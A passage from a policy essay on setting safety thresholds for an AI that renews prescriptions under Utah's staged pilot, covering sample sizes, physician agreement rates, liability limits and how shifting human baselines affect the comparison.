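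The first stage also provides evidence about the later ones, because the chain can count the errors the checker corrects and add those that an independent audit finds she missed.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah began a staged release in 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for $4. The AI questions the patient, checks a record of dispensed medicines, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start new medicines, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

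The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, sets out the stages. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they go to the pharmacy, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reports 250 reviews for each class of medicine. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes, so a separate count for each class would require 2,250 reviews before the AI worked without prior approval in all of them.

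The difference matters because 250 cases are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The monthly samples are even less likely to include rare mistakes. If the AI made one dangerous mistake per 1,000 renewals and handled 1,000 a month, a 10% sample would include a dangerous mistake only about once every ten months.

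The agreement names several measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. As written, the stages depend on the number of patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the AI must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the second stage. Without a number, margin or confidence level, deciding whether the AI has met this condition is a matter of judgment.

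### Which human is Utah using?

Utah's documents use two human comparators. The agreement includes a promise of "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, judged against clinical standards and physicians' decisions. This standard is close to that of a competent and careful physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) uses a lower standard, ordinary practice. In May the office considered whether the AI must see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. It pointed out that humans renew many prescriptions without one. Physicians covering for a colleague work through queues of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew medicines for people they have never treated, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. The office concluded that Doctronic should recommend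 sharing the record, or a free telehealth visit, but let patients decline both. A strict requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah's adults by one estimate.

To estimate whether the service reduces total harm, it should be compared with ordinary practice, and some patients would otherwise run out of medicine. But the office admits that little national data exists on how carefully physicians review renewals, so it compares how much information people and the AI have rather than how many patients they harm. It also concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that medical records matter most for long-term illnesses, the kind Doctronic treats. In Utah, a pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap, while the AI's renewal can last 90 days.

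One of the office's arguments is hard to reconcile with its own proposals. The office says that the list of medicines already leaves out those for which records would matter most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposes requiring current laboratory results for certain blood thinners on the list, and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. These precautions are sensible, and they amount to separate thresholds for separate uses. They also suggest that the original list was too broad.

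### How to read the agreement rates

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, the AI had recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information in the other 9%. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered it too cautious in 31% of them.

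Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that figure includes cases where the first physician didn't approve a renewal but a second one did. A second opinion used this way can only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the approvals and questioned 9% of them too, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

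Neither figure compares the AI with a person. To make that comparison, the state could mix in renewals written by physicians and see how often the reviewers approved those. If they also approved 91% of the physicians' renewals, the AI's result would look normal. The reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a side effect it never asked about.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that one of Doctronic's founders has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Agreement with doctors can't support that claim, because a system that agreed with them every time would repeat all their mistakes.

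About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but said outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures, which journalists obtained from the state, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Even if none of 600 renewals hurt anyone, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200.

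### Who had to prove what in Utah

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposed moving to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they were safe.

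These positions are compatible. As long as a physician approves every renewal, it is reasonable to let the trial continue unless someone finds a problem. Removing the physician creates a new risk, so the company should have to justify that change, preferably with independently checked evidence.

Utah has since moved in that direction. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has recruited independent evaluators. Two newer trials, one also for prescription renewals, need written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In a third, an AI prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, so they could find no errors even if the AI's error rate is 3%.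 Such limited review is easier to defend for a cream that may cause redness than for a blood thinner.

It also matters who bears the cost of mistakes after release. Doctronic's terms of service limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office proposed exempting renewals in the trial from this limit. Without that change, an injured patient would have borne most of the cost.

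Evidence from one stage also applies only to the system that was tested. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an AI after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A regulator can guard against this by sending a substantially changed system back to an earlier stage.

### When people get safer

A threshold based on human performance can become too lenient as people improve. The Department for Transport says that Britain aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If human drivers' rate of deaths and serious injuries fell that far, an automated car that still had half the earlier human rate would be 43% more dangerous than human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act requires that roads be safer with automated vehicles than they would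 otherwise be, so ministers can't keep comparing these vehicles with drivers from 2022.

Some improvements help both people and machines. Suppose the pharmacy's checkers start entering each prescription themselves before they look at the first entry, and now miss 15% of errors instead of 30%. The expert and checker then make 4.5 errors per 10,000 prescriptions, and the AI and checker make 1.5. The chain should tighten its threshold to match the improved expert and checker, though the AI and checker still make a third as many errors. Showing that they meet the new threshold takes longer, because the test now requires about 20,400 prescriptions with at most four errors.

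Other improvements help only people. If training cut the experts' errors from 30 to 8 per 10,000, an expert working with one of the original checkers would make 2.4 errors, while the AI and checker would still make 3. The AI would then be the worse choice, and a new AI of the same quality shouldn't pass.

A worse human record is a poor reason to lower the threshold, because it may not mean that people have become less careful. Suppose nine in ten prescriptions are easy, and experts make errors on 20 per 10,000 of the easy ones and 120 per 10,000 of the hard ones. Their overall rate is 30 per 10,000. If the AI takes over the easy prescriptions, the experts' rate rises to 120, although nobody has become worse at the job. The AI's rate of 10 should still be compared with the experts' rate of 20 on easy prescriptions. People may also lose skills that they no longer practice, and that loss shouldn't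 make the threshold easier for the AI to meet.

A regulator can apply a higher threshold to new systems immediately, but should be slower to withdraw one already in use. In the pharmacy, keeping the AI after the experts' training would result in 60 extra errors per million prescriptions, which is a reason to give the vendor a deadline for improving it. Withdrawing it at once would help only if the chain had enough newly trained experts to take over. Untrained ones working with the same checkers would make 900 errors per million, three times as many as the AI and checker.
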